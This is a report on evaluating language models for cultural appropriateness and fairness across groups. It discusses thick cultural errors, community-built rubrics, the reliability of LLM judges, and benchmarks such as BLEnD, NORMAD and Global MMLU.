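# Evaluating language models with culturally diverse raters and measures of cultural appropriateness

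## Why a correct answer can still be inappropriate or unfair

A large language model is a program that responds in text to a question or request, known as the prompt. Evaluation is how developers, buyers and regulators find out how good the responses are before they rely on them. Most evaluations count correct answers, but that count omits two things that matter to the people the responses affect. The first is cultural appropriateness, which is how far an answer fits and respects the norms, values and knowledge of the community it concerns or addresses. The second is equity impact, which is an unfair and avoidable difference between groups in what they gain or suffer from a system.

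### How an evaluation produces a score

Evaluators usually test a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, called items, and a fixed procedure for scoring them. In many benchmarks, each item is a question whose answer the benchmark's makers settled in advance, and the list of those answers is the answer key. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems. The model gives a short answer to each problem and gets a point only if that answer exactly matches the key. Accuracy is the share of items answered correctly, so a model that gets 900 of 1,000 right has an accuracy of 90%.

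Even this simple figure can measure two things. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. People who quote a score usually care about something closer to generalized accuracy.

Most language-model benchmarks use exact matching to score answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score and 40.7% used nothing else. Human ratings contributed to the score in 13.0% of benchmarks and were the only method in 1.8%.

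Evaluators use human ratings when there is no answer key. A rater reads an item, in these studies usually a prompt and the model's response, and scores it or marks what is wrong with it. Raters often work from a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. With a rubric for condolence letters, they might rate from 1 to 5 how correctly the letter addresses the family and how well its tone suits the occasion. Because human rating takes time and money, evaluators often give the rubric to another language model instead, called an LLM judge.

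The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI bodies from ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. In *Best Practice* (2026), it warns that deciding to automate grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can readily score instead of what they set out to measure. It advises them to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

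### The argument that accuracy is not enough

The argument against relying on accuracy alone has three premises. Open-ended requests have no single right answer, the same answer can suit one reader and offend or mislead another, and an average score doesn't show how errors are distributed across groups. If these premises hold, a model can score very well and still serve many of its users badly. Accuracy still matters, since a wrong dose of a medicine is wrong in every culture, but it is an incomplete measure.

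*JuICE* (2026), a dataset of cultural and linguistic errors in long model responses, gives the example of a model that is asked for a short story set in Bangladesh and puts its main character in a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, and the story contains no false statement. But a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall, a *tong er dokan*, and the coffee shop makes the scene feel as if it belonged somewhere else. An answer key can't catch this problem, because nobody could list every good story and a tea stall isn't the only correct setting. A story about a wealthy student in Dhaka, for example, could properly take place in a coffee shop.

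Methods that score free text without a rater do little to solve this problem. One approach is to compare the output with a reference text. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the short word sequences that the two texts share. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) explains that these metrics can give a correct answer a lower score because it is worded differently. Newer metrics convert both texts into numerical vectors and compare them. They handle paraphrase better but can miss a negation or a number. A story with one wrong kind of café in it would probably lose almost nothing on either type of metric.

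Another way is to break the open task into closed questions with an answer key, and *TALES* (2025) provides direct evidence on how well that works. In that study, 108 expert raters from 71 regions of India looked for cultural misrepresentations in stories that six popular models had written in English and 13 Indian languages. They found errors across the models, and these were worse in the Indian languages and for lesser-known regions. The models consistently made errors about social practices, social norms and food. The researchers then turned the marked passages into standalone questions about cultural knowledge, which models answered with "surprisingly high accuracy". A test with a key would therefore have given these models a good mark for cultural knowledge despite the errors in their stories. Because the questions came from those errors, it is hard to argue that the test covered the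 wrong topics.

The second premise is that the same words and facts can affect readers differently. *JuICE* also gives an example of this, a story set in Indonesia that describes the scent of jasmine, *melati*, as one of the city's pleasant smells. Many readers elsewhere would pass over the phrase or enjoy it, but an Indonesian reader would associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies.

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is a typical breakfast dish?" as an example. Almost any answer is true somewhere but wrong for most of the people who might ask. The paper also mentions a meal plan that recommends ingredients that are taboo for the person who requested it, though such a plan could be nutritionally sound.

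This premise doesn't apply to every request. Dev and colleagues separate culturally laden requests like these from culturally agnostic ones, such as the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit. There is little point in asking raters from five countries about the agnostic kind. Dev and colleagues do, however, count Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, as culturally laden because it belongs to a particular tradition, even though its postures follow one standard everywhere.

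Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 from speakers of a country's majority language and 200 from speakers of a minority language.

| Users | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language speakers | 800 | 776 | 24 | 97% |
| Minority-language speakers | 200 | 124 | 76 | 62% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by their share of the questions. If a model is right 97% of the time for majority-language speakers, who ask 80% of the questions, and 62% of the time for minority-language speakers, who ask the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90. Minority-language speakers get 76% of the wrong answers, but the overall score would be the same if the model were right 90% of the time for both groups. It would also stay the same if an update raised the majority's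 accuracy to 99% and cut the minority's to 54%, because each point gained on 80% of the questions makes up for four points lost on the other 20%. Smaller groups affect the score even less. A community that asks 1% of the questions can't lower it by more than one point, even if every answer it receives is wrong.

A published score also weights each group by its share of the benchmark's items rather than its share of the model's users. If only 5% of the benchmark's items were in the minority language, the same model would score about 95%, while its users would get correct answers 90% of the time. Estimating NIST's generalized accuracy wouldn't fix this, because it covers questions like those in the benchmark, which includes few of the minority's questions.

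A high aggregate score can hide large gaps between languages. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote commonsense questions by hand, and for one part of the benchmark they translated the same questions into 131 language varieties. Leading models did well in aggregate, but their accuracy on the translated questions differed by as much as 68% between languages. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but the aggregate score can't show whether they have.

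Strictly speaking, the third premise is an objection to averaging rather than to accuracy. Reporting accuracy separately for each group answers it, and McKinney and colleagues recommend that evaluators of medical models plan such subgroup analyses in advance. The other two premises are harder to address, because a score that doesn't reflect the coffee shop still won't reflect it when split by group.

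### What health-care evaluators have measured

In *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 519 studies by what they measured. Accuracy was the primary dimension in 95.4%, while 15.8% assessed fairness, bias or toxicity. Most (84.2%) tested question answering, where answer keys are easy to obtain, and only 3.3% tested conversation. Just 5% used data from the care of real patients.

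That review is now out of date, because its studies appeared between January 2022 and February 2024 and the field has grown greatly since. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies up to September 2025, of which 1,704 still used exam-style tasks.

Newer counts of fairness work suggest some improvement, though none is directly comparable with the old one. In *Bias Evaluation in Medical Applications of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2026) covered the literature up to June 2025. They found 278 studies of medical applications that explicitly assessed bias and 757 otherwise eligible studies that did not, so about 27% assessed it. This doesn't establish a rise from the earlier 15.8%, because Bedi and colleagues counted toxicity in the same category as bias and drew their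 studies from a different set of databases.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a third and higher figure, placing 37.7% of 247 studies under "fairness and inclusiveness". However, the keywords for that category included "concise" and "comprehensive", so a study that only scored answers for brevity could be counted. The 27% is probably the best of the three figures as a guide to recent practice, and it implies that nearly three quarters of medical evaluations could not have detected an unfair difference between groups. Cultural appropriateness is even harder to find in these counts. Matsuoka and colleagues sorted studies into 11 domains, and none of them has that name.

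### Is appropriateness only accuracy about local customs?

A sceptic might accept the examples but dispute the conclusion, arguing that the models in these stories made factual mistakes about customs. It is a fact that people in Bangladesh drink tea at roadside stalls and that jasmine has a place at Indonesian funerals. The remedy would then be an answer key that covers more customs.

The sceptic is right that an ordinary benchmark with an answer key can catch many cultural mistakes without a panel of raters. The wrong date for a festival, for example, is a thin error, meaning one that a person can check against a fact. The disagreement is over thick errors, which take interpretation to recognize, such as a wrong connotation or the omission of a custom that should be included.

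In *JuICE*, 44 native-speaker raters from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh read 1,050 responses consisting of stories, creative ideas and how-to advice. Two raters marked each response independently, and an error stayed in the dataset only if every human who checked it agreed. Of the errors that people found, 46.5% were thick. The rest were thin, and included language mistakes as well as false statements about a culture.

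The researchers also ran an automatic fact-checker on the responses, as a sceptic might suggest, and used the F1 score to compare what it flagged with what the raters had marked. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. The fact-checker scored 0.20 with evidence from Wikipedia and 0.12 with evidence from Google Search.

Those numbers are dismal, but a sceptic could blame the sources. Perhaps Wikipedia has too little about daily life in Bangladesh, and a better encyclopedia would be enough. One of the dataset's own examples gives this objection some support. A model wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automatic check against a list of documented norms accepted the claim because it seemed to agree with an entry saying that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. The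 Korean raters objected that no such desserts exist. *JuICE* classes the mistake as thick, but whether the desserts exist seems like a fact that somebody could have looked up.

The better reply to the sceptic is that a fact-checker can test only the claims a text contains. The sentence about jasmine contains no claim about funerals, only the claim that the air smells pleasant, which may be true. Omissions are harder still to check, because advice that leaves out an indispensable courtesy has no sentence about it to test. *TALES* showed that even where evaluators can restate an error as a question of fact, a model may answer that question correctly and still make the error when generating text.

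Evaluation still needs raters even if cultural appropriateness is treated as a matter of fact. "Indonesian readers associate jasmine with funerals" is itself true or false, so one could reasonably call the jasmine sentence inaccurate about its readers. But the way to establish such a fact is to ask Indonesian readers how the sentence strikes them.

Associations are also hard to record in an answer key. Unlike a festival's date, an association may be strong for some readers in a country and faint for others, and it can fade over a generation. *JuICE* acknowledges that its own labels may lean towards the errors that younger and better-educated people notice, because its raters came mainly from university communities.

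### Inappropriate and unfair are different failures

Cultural appropriateness and equity impact need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because both concern groups that an average can leave out. A reader who knows the culture can often judge from a single response whether it is appropriate. Equity impact is a difference between groups, so assessing it requires comparing what each group receives.

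Suppose two people describe the same chest pain to a medical chatbot in messages that differ only in the sender's name and home town. The model tells one to see a doctor that day and the other to rest and see how it goes. Both replies are courteous and idiomatic, and neither contains a false statement. Raters from the second person's community who read only the second reply might well give it full marks for appropriateness. The unfairness appears when someone compares the two replies. One method that Gupta and colleagues found in studies of medical bias, counterfactual testing, makes this comparison by changing the group and keeping everything else the same.

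The jasmine story is inappropriate for its Indonesian readers, but it isn't unfair if the same model makes equally serious mistakes about everyone else's customs. No group is then worse off than another, and nobody has lost money, health or access to a service because of the story. The wrong answers behind the language gap in *Global PIQA* were inaccurate but broke no custom, because the translated questions were meant to be culturally agnostic. The gap becomes a matter of equity when speakers of the languages a model handles less well depend on its answers and someone could have prevented the gap.

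Inappropriate answers can also lead to unfairness. Dev and colleagues list two separate risks. A model that doesn't grasp local norms is less helpful to the people who live by them, and communities it serves badly lose access to benefits that others enjoy. A few tone-deaf stories scattered across users are a quality problem. They become an inequity if they go mainly to people from lesser-known regions, as the pattern in *TALES* suggests they might, and those people give up on a tool that helps their neighbours. Evaluators can find the tone-deaf stories from raters' appropriateness scores, but to detect the inequity they also have to know who received the stories and what happened to those people afterwards.

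## Defining cultural appropriateness and writing a rubric for it

Before raters can score a message for cultural appropriateness, someone has to define what makes it appropriate. Two people could agree that a condolence letter should respect a community's norms but look for different things when they read it. Social scientists have the same problem with concepts such as political ideology and job satisfaction, and they have an established way of defining such concepts and measuring them.

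### From a loose idea to a measurement

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described this sequence in 2001, and Hanna Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people who evaluate generative AI should adopt it. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, explain the sequence and try it out. It has four levels:

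1. The background concept is the loose idea people start with, such as "culturally appropriate".
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition of that idea for the purpose at hand.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever turns the definition into scores, such as a person with a list of criteria or a language model with a prompt.
4. The measurements are the scores that particular outputs receive.

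Johnson and colleagues treat the written criteria of a rubric as the definition, and the person or model applying them as the instrument.

Wallach and colleagues see an advantage in separating the definition from the scoring method, because different people can contribute to each. Blind people, for example, can explain what makes a picture of a guide cane respectful without knowing how to set up an automatic judge. In most evaluations, such people join only at the end, to rate outputs on criteria that researchers have already chosen.

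Evaluators who choose a scoring method too early also tend to adopt the definition built into it. Some evaluators of image models have measured diversity with software that classifies skin tone. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, object that in many cultures skin tone may not be an important way of telling social groups apart. A participant from Kashmir made a similar point to them about hijabs. Pictures of women wearing hijabs might count as diverse elsewhere, but Kashmir is mostly Muslim, and this participant also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who weren't Muslim.

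Evaluators can revise their definition of cultural appropriateness later. Adcock and Collier expected researchers to return to a definition when some part of it proved too hard to measure reliably. Evaluators who wrote theirs down at the start can at least say what they changed and why.

### What the definition should cover

Johnson and colleagues start with a loose definition of cultural appropriateness, similar to the one used so far in this report, and leave the community to specify the rest. Dev and colleagues instead define an ability of the model, which they call cultural intelligence. It begins with cultural sensing, the ability to detect that a request depends on culture. Cultural scoping is the ability to work out which culture is relevant. The cue may be explicit ("in Tokyo") or implicit (a mention of *poriyal*, a Tamil dish).

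Cultural fluency is the ability to produce a good answer for that culture, and Dev and colleagues divide it into three parts:

- Epistemic fidelity is accurate and broad knowledge. Asked about Christian weddings in Kerala, a model should know the *minnukettu* ceremony.
- Representational richness is a fair picture of the variety within a culture. A description of breakfast in India should include the *parathas* of the north as well as the *idli* and *dosa* of the south.
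- Pragmatic proficiency is skill in suiting content and tone to the people involved. In a formal Japanese business email, for example, a casual "no worries" has to become something in honorific language.

The rating of a single answer may not show which ability a model lacks. For example, a model might be asked, "Is it polite to leave food on my plate?" According to Dev and colleagues, leftovers signal abundance in China and are polite, while in Japan they may seem wasteful. A rater in Shanghai would rightly mark down an answer that covered only Japan. A developer would need to know whether the model lacked knowledge about China or failed to allow for a Chinese user, and the low mark wouldn't show which. The framework is therefore more useful for diagnosing a model than for rating one response. Dev and colleagues offer it as a roadmap, with example prompts but no scores for any model.

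AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks to see what each one assumes culture to be, and found four framings. Condolences show how much the choice matters:

- Culture as knowledge consists of facts, traditions and symbols. A test might ask what colour mourners wear. CulturalBench is a benchmark of this kind.
- Culture as preference consists of shared values and attitudes. A test might ask whether it is acceptable to telephone a bereaved family on the day of the death. NormAd, which covers everyday etiquette in 75 countries, belongs here.
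- Culture as dynamics is what people do in a particular situation, with particular others. A test might have the model write to a bereaved supervisor. Moral Stories is one of the benchmarks AlKhamissi and colleagues place here.
- Culture as bias consists of stereotypes and discriminatory patterns. A test might compare the messages a model writes for families of different religions. BBQ, a set of questions that probe for stereotypes, is an example.

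Most of the prominent benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and preference. We can't estimate the proportions in the whole field from hand-picked benchmarks, but this pattern is consistent with exact matching being the dominant scoring method, since facts and survey answers are easy to put in an answer key.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also list six recurring faults. Benchmark makers draw material from platforms whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban. They treat a country as a culture and a few annotators as representative of a whole group. They reduce moral judgements to survey scales, assume that members of a culture agree, and leave out the context of situations. Rubric writers can easily repeat the last two faults. A criterion such as "the tone is suitably formal" means little unless the rubric specifies who is writing to whom.

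### Thick evaluation and five kinds of cultural error

Qadri and colleagues took the distinction between thin and thick description from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his example, a thin description of a wink reports that someone closed one eye, while a thick description explains what the wink meant to the people who exchanged it. By this standard, most evaluations of cultural images are thin because they check whether the right objects are present but not what the scene would mean to a local viewer.

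To find out what local viewers look for, Qadri and colleagues ran workshops with 37 people, 11 each from Sri Lanka and Pakistan and 15 from India. Each participant first wrote prompts from their own experience, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented alone on the generated images. The researchers deliberately didn't define a "good" representation. The participants then compared their views in a meeting of about four hours. An image could be objectionable even if nothing in it was physically wrong. One participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at a press club because women go there to protest, and these women looked "like they are here for a picnic".

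The researchers sorted the comments into five dimensions, which *JuICE* later adapted into error categories for text. The examples below all come from responses about Indonesia.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A checkable fact about the culture is false | A bachelor's degree in environmental science at Universitas Gadjah Mada, which has no such programme |
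| Cultural incoherence | Real elements of the culture appear in an unnatural combination | Making the snacks *klepon* and *lumpia* as an activity in an educational garden, in a list otherwise about farming |
| Cultural specificity error | The text draws a cultural concept too broadly or too narrowly | Religious activities and Islamic study treated as the same thing, though the state recognizes six religions |
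| Cultural connotation error | The text mishandles what something symbolizes or how it feels | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, when a sudden smell of it suggests that a spirit is present |
| Cultural missingness | The text omits something essential | A list of minority religions without Catholicism or Confucianism |

Of these five categories, *JuICE* counts only inaccuracy as thin. The boundaries between categories are less clear than the table suggests. When people sorted a sample of 191 errors into the dataset's categories, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The five categories are probably more useful as a checklist for drafting criteria than as separate scores.

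The dataset also has a category for failures of tone and register, which matter a great deal in a condolence message. One such failure is using the English phrase "Nailed it!" to encourage Koreans, who would be more likely to use *hapgyeok*, the Korean word for passing an exam.

### Rubrics drawn from community workshops

Qadri and colleagues identified what people look for but didn't turn it into a rubric. Johnson and colleagues did so with ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine participants from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille), the Tamil Nadu group discussed the *pallanguzhi* (a board game) and the *mridangam* (a drum), and the Kerala group discussed the *kasavu* saree and the *chundan vallam* (a long racing boat).

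The researchers generated images of each object, grouped them by appearance and picked some from every group, so that participants wouldn't have to comment on the same mistake repeatedly. For the UK workshops they added real photographs. Participants heard a scenario, such as a company choosing pictures for a tourism advertisement, then looked at up to 16 images one at a time and said whether the company could show each one, and why.

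The session format varied by community. Each blind or low-vision participant in the UK brought a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative, and the facilitator read out a description of every image in sessions of 45 to 90 minutes. The Indian participants met for two hours in groups of four or five and gave their own ratings before discussing them as a group. At the end, the UK participants listed what a correct picture has to show and what can vary, while the Indian groups ranked the sets of images and looked for varieties of the object that the researchers had missed.

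To write the rubrics, the researchers then separated the visible features participants had mentioned from the reasons they gave, and dropped features that seemed less essential or that people disputed. For example, participants disagreed about whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, so the rubric doesn't mention tape. Each object ended up with between five and ten yes-or-no criteria. A picture of a guide cane has to show a long, straight stick with some white on it and a tip at the bottom. It must not show a deformed cane, a curved handle, a wooden walking stick or candy-cane stripes. An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion.

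Participants in all three communities raised two concerns. The first was whether the object would work. Participants imagined holding the cane, and pointed out that players use the straps along a *mridangam* to tune it. The second was whether the object could be mistaken for something else. One participant said, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a rubric for each object. Its saree rubric overlapped heavily with the community's, though it allowed silk where participants insisted on cotton. Its rubric for the braille notetaker was much worse. It required a screen, which many of these devices lack because their users can't see one, and it required only "rows of raised dots", though braille is unreadable unless the dots form valid cells. The *mridangam* rubric left out the black disc on each drumhead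 that gives the instrument its tone. The researchers made this comparison themselves with one GPT-4o rubric per object, so it illustrates possible errors but doesn't measure how often they occur, and a newer model might well include the disc.

The workshops would still be needed even if models knew more, however. Braille notetakers come with either a standard keyboard or a braille one, so a picture of either is accurate. Blind participants consistently preferred to see the braille keyboard, partly because it supports their campaign for public spending on accessible technology. A model that could describe both keyboards perfectly would still have no standing to make that choice for them.

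When Johnson and colleagues applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the majority view of participants for over 80% of images. They acknowledge that this test is partly circular, since the rubrics came from the same judgements. Simple agreement can also overstate a rubric's accuracy when most images are unacceptable. Participants accepted only two of the 16 *mridangam* images and the rubric rejected all 16, so agreement was 88% even though the rubric missed both acceptable images. Participants also disagreed with each other about 13% of the boat images and 63% of the *pallanguzhi* images.

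### What happened when a model applied the rubrics

The researchers next generated 50 new images of each object with five image models. The team member who had written each rubric applied it by hand, and GPT-4o applied it automatically. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of images that the person failed. This is also how often a judge that failed every image would have agreed with the person.

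| Object | Criteria | Passed by person | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if every image fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 7 | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 9 | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* | 8 | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* | 9 | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| *Kasavu* saree | 5 | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan vallam* | 10 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

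GPT-4o agreed with the person 78% to 88% of the time, but the judge that never looked at the images would have done better for four of the six objects and equally well for the saree. GPT-4o clearly did better only for the guide cane. It was too lenient for every object except the *pallanguzhi*, for which it passed just 22% of the images that the person had passed.

GPT-4o's agreement with the person varied widely by criterion. They agreed 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether braille was valid. The person found valid braille in 10% of the images and GPT-4o found it in 66%. Agreement was above 80% for 44% of the 48 criteria and below 50% for 10%. GPT-4o did worst on shapes, arrangements and materials, which were often the features participants cared about most. Current models are probably better at reading images, but anyone checking a newer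 judge should still report agreement for each criterion, and separately for acceptable and unacceptable items.

### Writing a rubric for a condolence message

The study concerns pictures of single objects, and Qadri and colleagues, who also worked with images, leave open how thick evaluation should work in other media. *JuICE* gives some evidence that the five categories apply to text, since its native speakers found text errors that fit each of them. The workshop procedure should also work for text. Participants can read a varied set of messages, say which ones they would send and why, and then list what a good message needs.

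Criteria for text will differ from criteria for pictures. What is appropriate in a message depends on the relationship between sender and reader. Many faults in a text are also things it omits or only implies, and a criterion can't refer to those the way it can refer to a visible detail such as a curved handle. It helps to list acceptable phrases and to make some criteria conditional. For example, the boat rubric's rules about rowers count as met if the picture has no rowers.

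Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can write condolence messages for office workers in Java, Indonesia. The background concept is an appropriate condolence message. The systematized concept has to be narrower, and might be a message in Indonesian, from a junior employee to a supervisor whose mother has died, that people who work in such offices would be willing to send unchanged. A workshop might then produce criteria like the invented ones below.

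| Criterion (yes or no) | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The message addresses the supervisor as *Ibu*, the respectful form for a woman | Tone and register |
| It expresses sorrow in an accepted phrase such as *turut berduka cita* | Missingness |
| If the request doesn't give the family's religion, the message contains no prayer or phrase particular to one religion | Specificity |
| It contains no image that suggests spirits or bad luck, such as a sudden scent of jasmine | Connotation |
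| It doesn't mention deadlines or other work | Incoherence |

No criterion covers inaccuracy, because a short condolence message states hardly any facts about the culture. Suppose the request doesn't mention religion, and the model writes a warm and respectful message that ends with an Islamic prayer. The message meets four of the five criteria and fails the one about religion. It is inappropriate under the rule Johnson and colleagues used, but an evaluator who reports the share of criteria met would give it 80%.

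The all-or-nothing rule is simple, but it gets harsher as a rubric gets longer. If messages meet each criterion 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, 59% of messages will pass a rubric with five criteria (0.9 to the fifth power) and only 35% will pass one with ten. The boat's rubric is twice as long as the saree's, so a higher pass rate for the saree would not show that models know more about sarees.

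Before using a rubric, its writers should have someone who wasn't at the workshop try applying it. Johnson and colleagues had a second team member apply each rubric. The share of images whose final labels matched the first person's ranged from 64% for the guide cane to 100% for the boat, for which the first person had passed no images. Some differences came from loose wording. Under the rubric, a cane "must have sections that are a white color", which the second person took to mean at least two sections, and writing "at least one section" would fix this.

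Agreement was lower, at only 58%, on a rule against "heavy embellishments" on the saree. The rubric's writer remembered participants saying that a decorated border was fine but decoration on the body of the saree was not. The second person didn't know this and allowed no decoration at all. In the condolence rubric, the criterion about spirits and bad luck would probably cause similar disagreement, so it should include examples of acceptable and unacceptable images.

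### The objection that a rubric freezes a culture

Cultures change and their members disagree about them, so a fixed list of criteria can become outdated or favor one view. In workshops held by Qadri and colleagues, an Indian participant remembered a mother and grandmother who covered their heads, but no longer saw any woman in a village do so. Two participants in Pakistan disagreed about pictures of women in traditional dress. One thought the pictures should show the culture rather than a small minority of women, and the other wanted one picture in four to show "a woman from a modern society". A yes-or-no criterion about dress would have to favor one of these views.

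Leaving out disputed features, as Johnson and colleagues did with the red tape, doesn't fully avoid the problem. They acknowledge that it may reproduce the dominant view, because it keeps only the features that nobody at the workshop challenged. Dev and colleagues add that strict scoring against existing norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo, since people within a community may be trying to change those norms.

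Evaluators can revise a rubric when norms change. Dev and colleagues propose keeping a store of cultural knowledge separate from the test items, so that evaluators can update a norm without rebuilding the test. They also argue that writing norms down lets developers deliberately override harmful ones, which is harder when a score rests only on raters' impressions. This is an advantage, but it leaves developers to decide which norms are harmful, and Qadri and colleagues want communities to share that kind of power. Revising a rubric also makes scores harder to compare over time. Evaluators who change a criterion should rescore the older model's outputs under the new wording, so they can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the model or the rubric.

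A rubric can also record a dispute instead of settling it. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize six of their benchmarks for treating majority votes as the truth. They recommend that evaluators keep annotators' reasons, track how views change, and let community members say which disagreements matter. The criterion about religious phrases would suit this approach. Some participants might find an Islamic phrase natural because most of their colleagues are Muslim, while others might find it presumptuous. The evaluators could keep the criterion, mark it as disputed, exclude it from the overall pass mark, and report how many participants held each view.

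Neither reply deals with knowledge that people can't put into words. Some participants in Qadri and colleagues' study could say only that an image had the wrong "vibe", and revising the rubric can't turn that into a criterion. A partial remedy is to ask raters, after they have applied the criteria, whether they would send the message themselves and, if not, why. If they repeatedly reject messages that meet all five criteria, the rubric is missing something, and their comments are the best place to look for it.

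## Choosing existing tests or writing new prompts

To get responses for raters to score with a rubric, evaluators can take prompts from an existing test or write their own. Existing tests are cheap and make it easy to compare models. Some have fixed answers, and others give the model an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. Neither kind shows whether members of a community would accept what a model writes for them, though a fixed-answer test can reveal that the model lacks knowledge it would need.

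### Tests with fixed answers

Language models learn heavily from online sources such as Wikipedia, which leave out much of what people know about daily life in their own country. *BLEnD* (2024) tests this everyday knowledge in 13 languages and 16 countries and regions, with separate questions for North and South Korea, which share a language. In one under-represented setting, performance fell to 12.18%. A developer can tell from a score that low, without asking raters, that the model isn't ready for that setting.

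A good result is harder to interpret. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha et al., 2025) points out that models asked about West Java kept naming the same dish, *seblak*. An answer key that accepts *seblak* would mark it right every time, so the score wouldn't show that the model had reduced the region's food to one dish.

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests judgement instead of recall, using 2,633 short scenes about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, a guest finishes everything on his plate, and the model has to say whether this was acceptable. The scene names no country. One version of the prompt adds only the country, Egypt. Another adds the country and a general value, appreciation of the host's effort. The last gives the rule itself, that guests should leave a little food, which makes the correct answer "no". Comparing the versions helps to distinguish a model that doesn't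 know a rule from one that can't apply it.

The best models in that study were right 51% to 56% of the time when given only the country, and 59% to 63% when also given the value. When given the rule, the best model reached 87.6%, compared with 95.6% for people. Random guessing among the three possible answers (yes, no and neutral) would score about 33%. All these models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from their scores.

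The test is also narrow. Every scene is in English, GPT-4 wrote them, and the norms come from one Australian educational resource, the Cultural Atlas. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it captures only the dominant culture of each country. A high score therefore means that a model's answers match the Cultural Atlas when someone asks it directly about manners, but the same model might still plan a dinner that breaks those norms.

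A translated exam can still test knowledge of the culture it was written for. Developers often translate MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions written in English on 57 subjects, to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 of its questions. The annotators found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and 86.5% of the culture tags they assigned were Western. One question is about voting behaviour in the United States, so a Hindi translation of it still tests knowledge of that country.

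Singh and colleagues call these culture-dependent questions "culturally sensitive", meaning that answering them takes cultural knowledge, not that they are offensive. They ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample, on the culture-dependent questions and on the remaining questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, models changed places more on the culture-dependent questions than on the remaining ones. In French, for example, Qwen 2.5 7B fell three places on the culture-dependent questions and Aya Expanse 32B rose two.

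This effect is probably smaller than the paper's averages suggest. The paper reports an average shift of 7.3 positions on the culture-dependent questions and 3.7 on the others, but these figures appear to be totals over all 14 models in a language, because no model moved more than three places in any of the human-translated languages. The two sets of questions also differ in subject. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up a third of the annotated sample but only 2.9% of the culture-dependent questions, so a model could climb the ranking by being good at history and the social sciences. Evaluators who use Global-MMLU should report both subsets, as its makers advise, but shouldn't treat the culture-dependent score as a measure of how well a model serves Hindi or Yoruba speakers.

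### Scores that compare a model with a survey

Survey-based tests have no correct answers. The evaluator gives a model questions from an opinion survey, such as the World Values Survey, and measures how closely its answers match those of a country's respondents. One common score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical proportions.

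Suppose 70% of a country's respondents agree with a statement and 30% disagree, while the model's answers split 95% to 5%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Average the two sets of proportions. The midpoint is 82.5% agree and 17.5% disagree.
2. Measure how far the model is from the midpoint. For each option, multiply the model's proportion by the base-2 logarithm of that proportion divided by the midpoint's, then add the results: 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.825) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.175) = 0.103.
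3. Do the same for the country: 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.825) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.175) = 0.067.
4. Average the two results, which gives 0.085, and take the square root, which gives a distance of 0.29.
5. Subtract the distance from 1. The similarity is 0.71.

With natural logarithms the same answers would score 0.76, so two published scores are comparable only if they use the same base.

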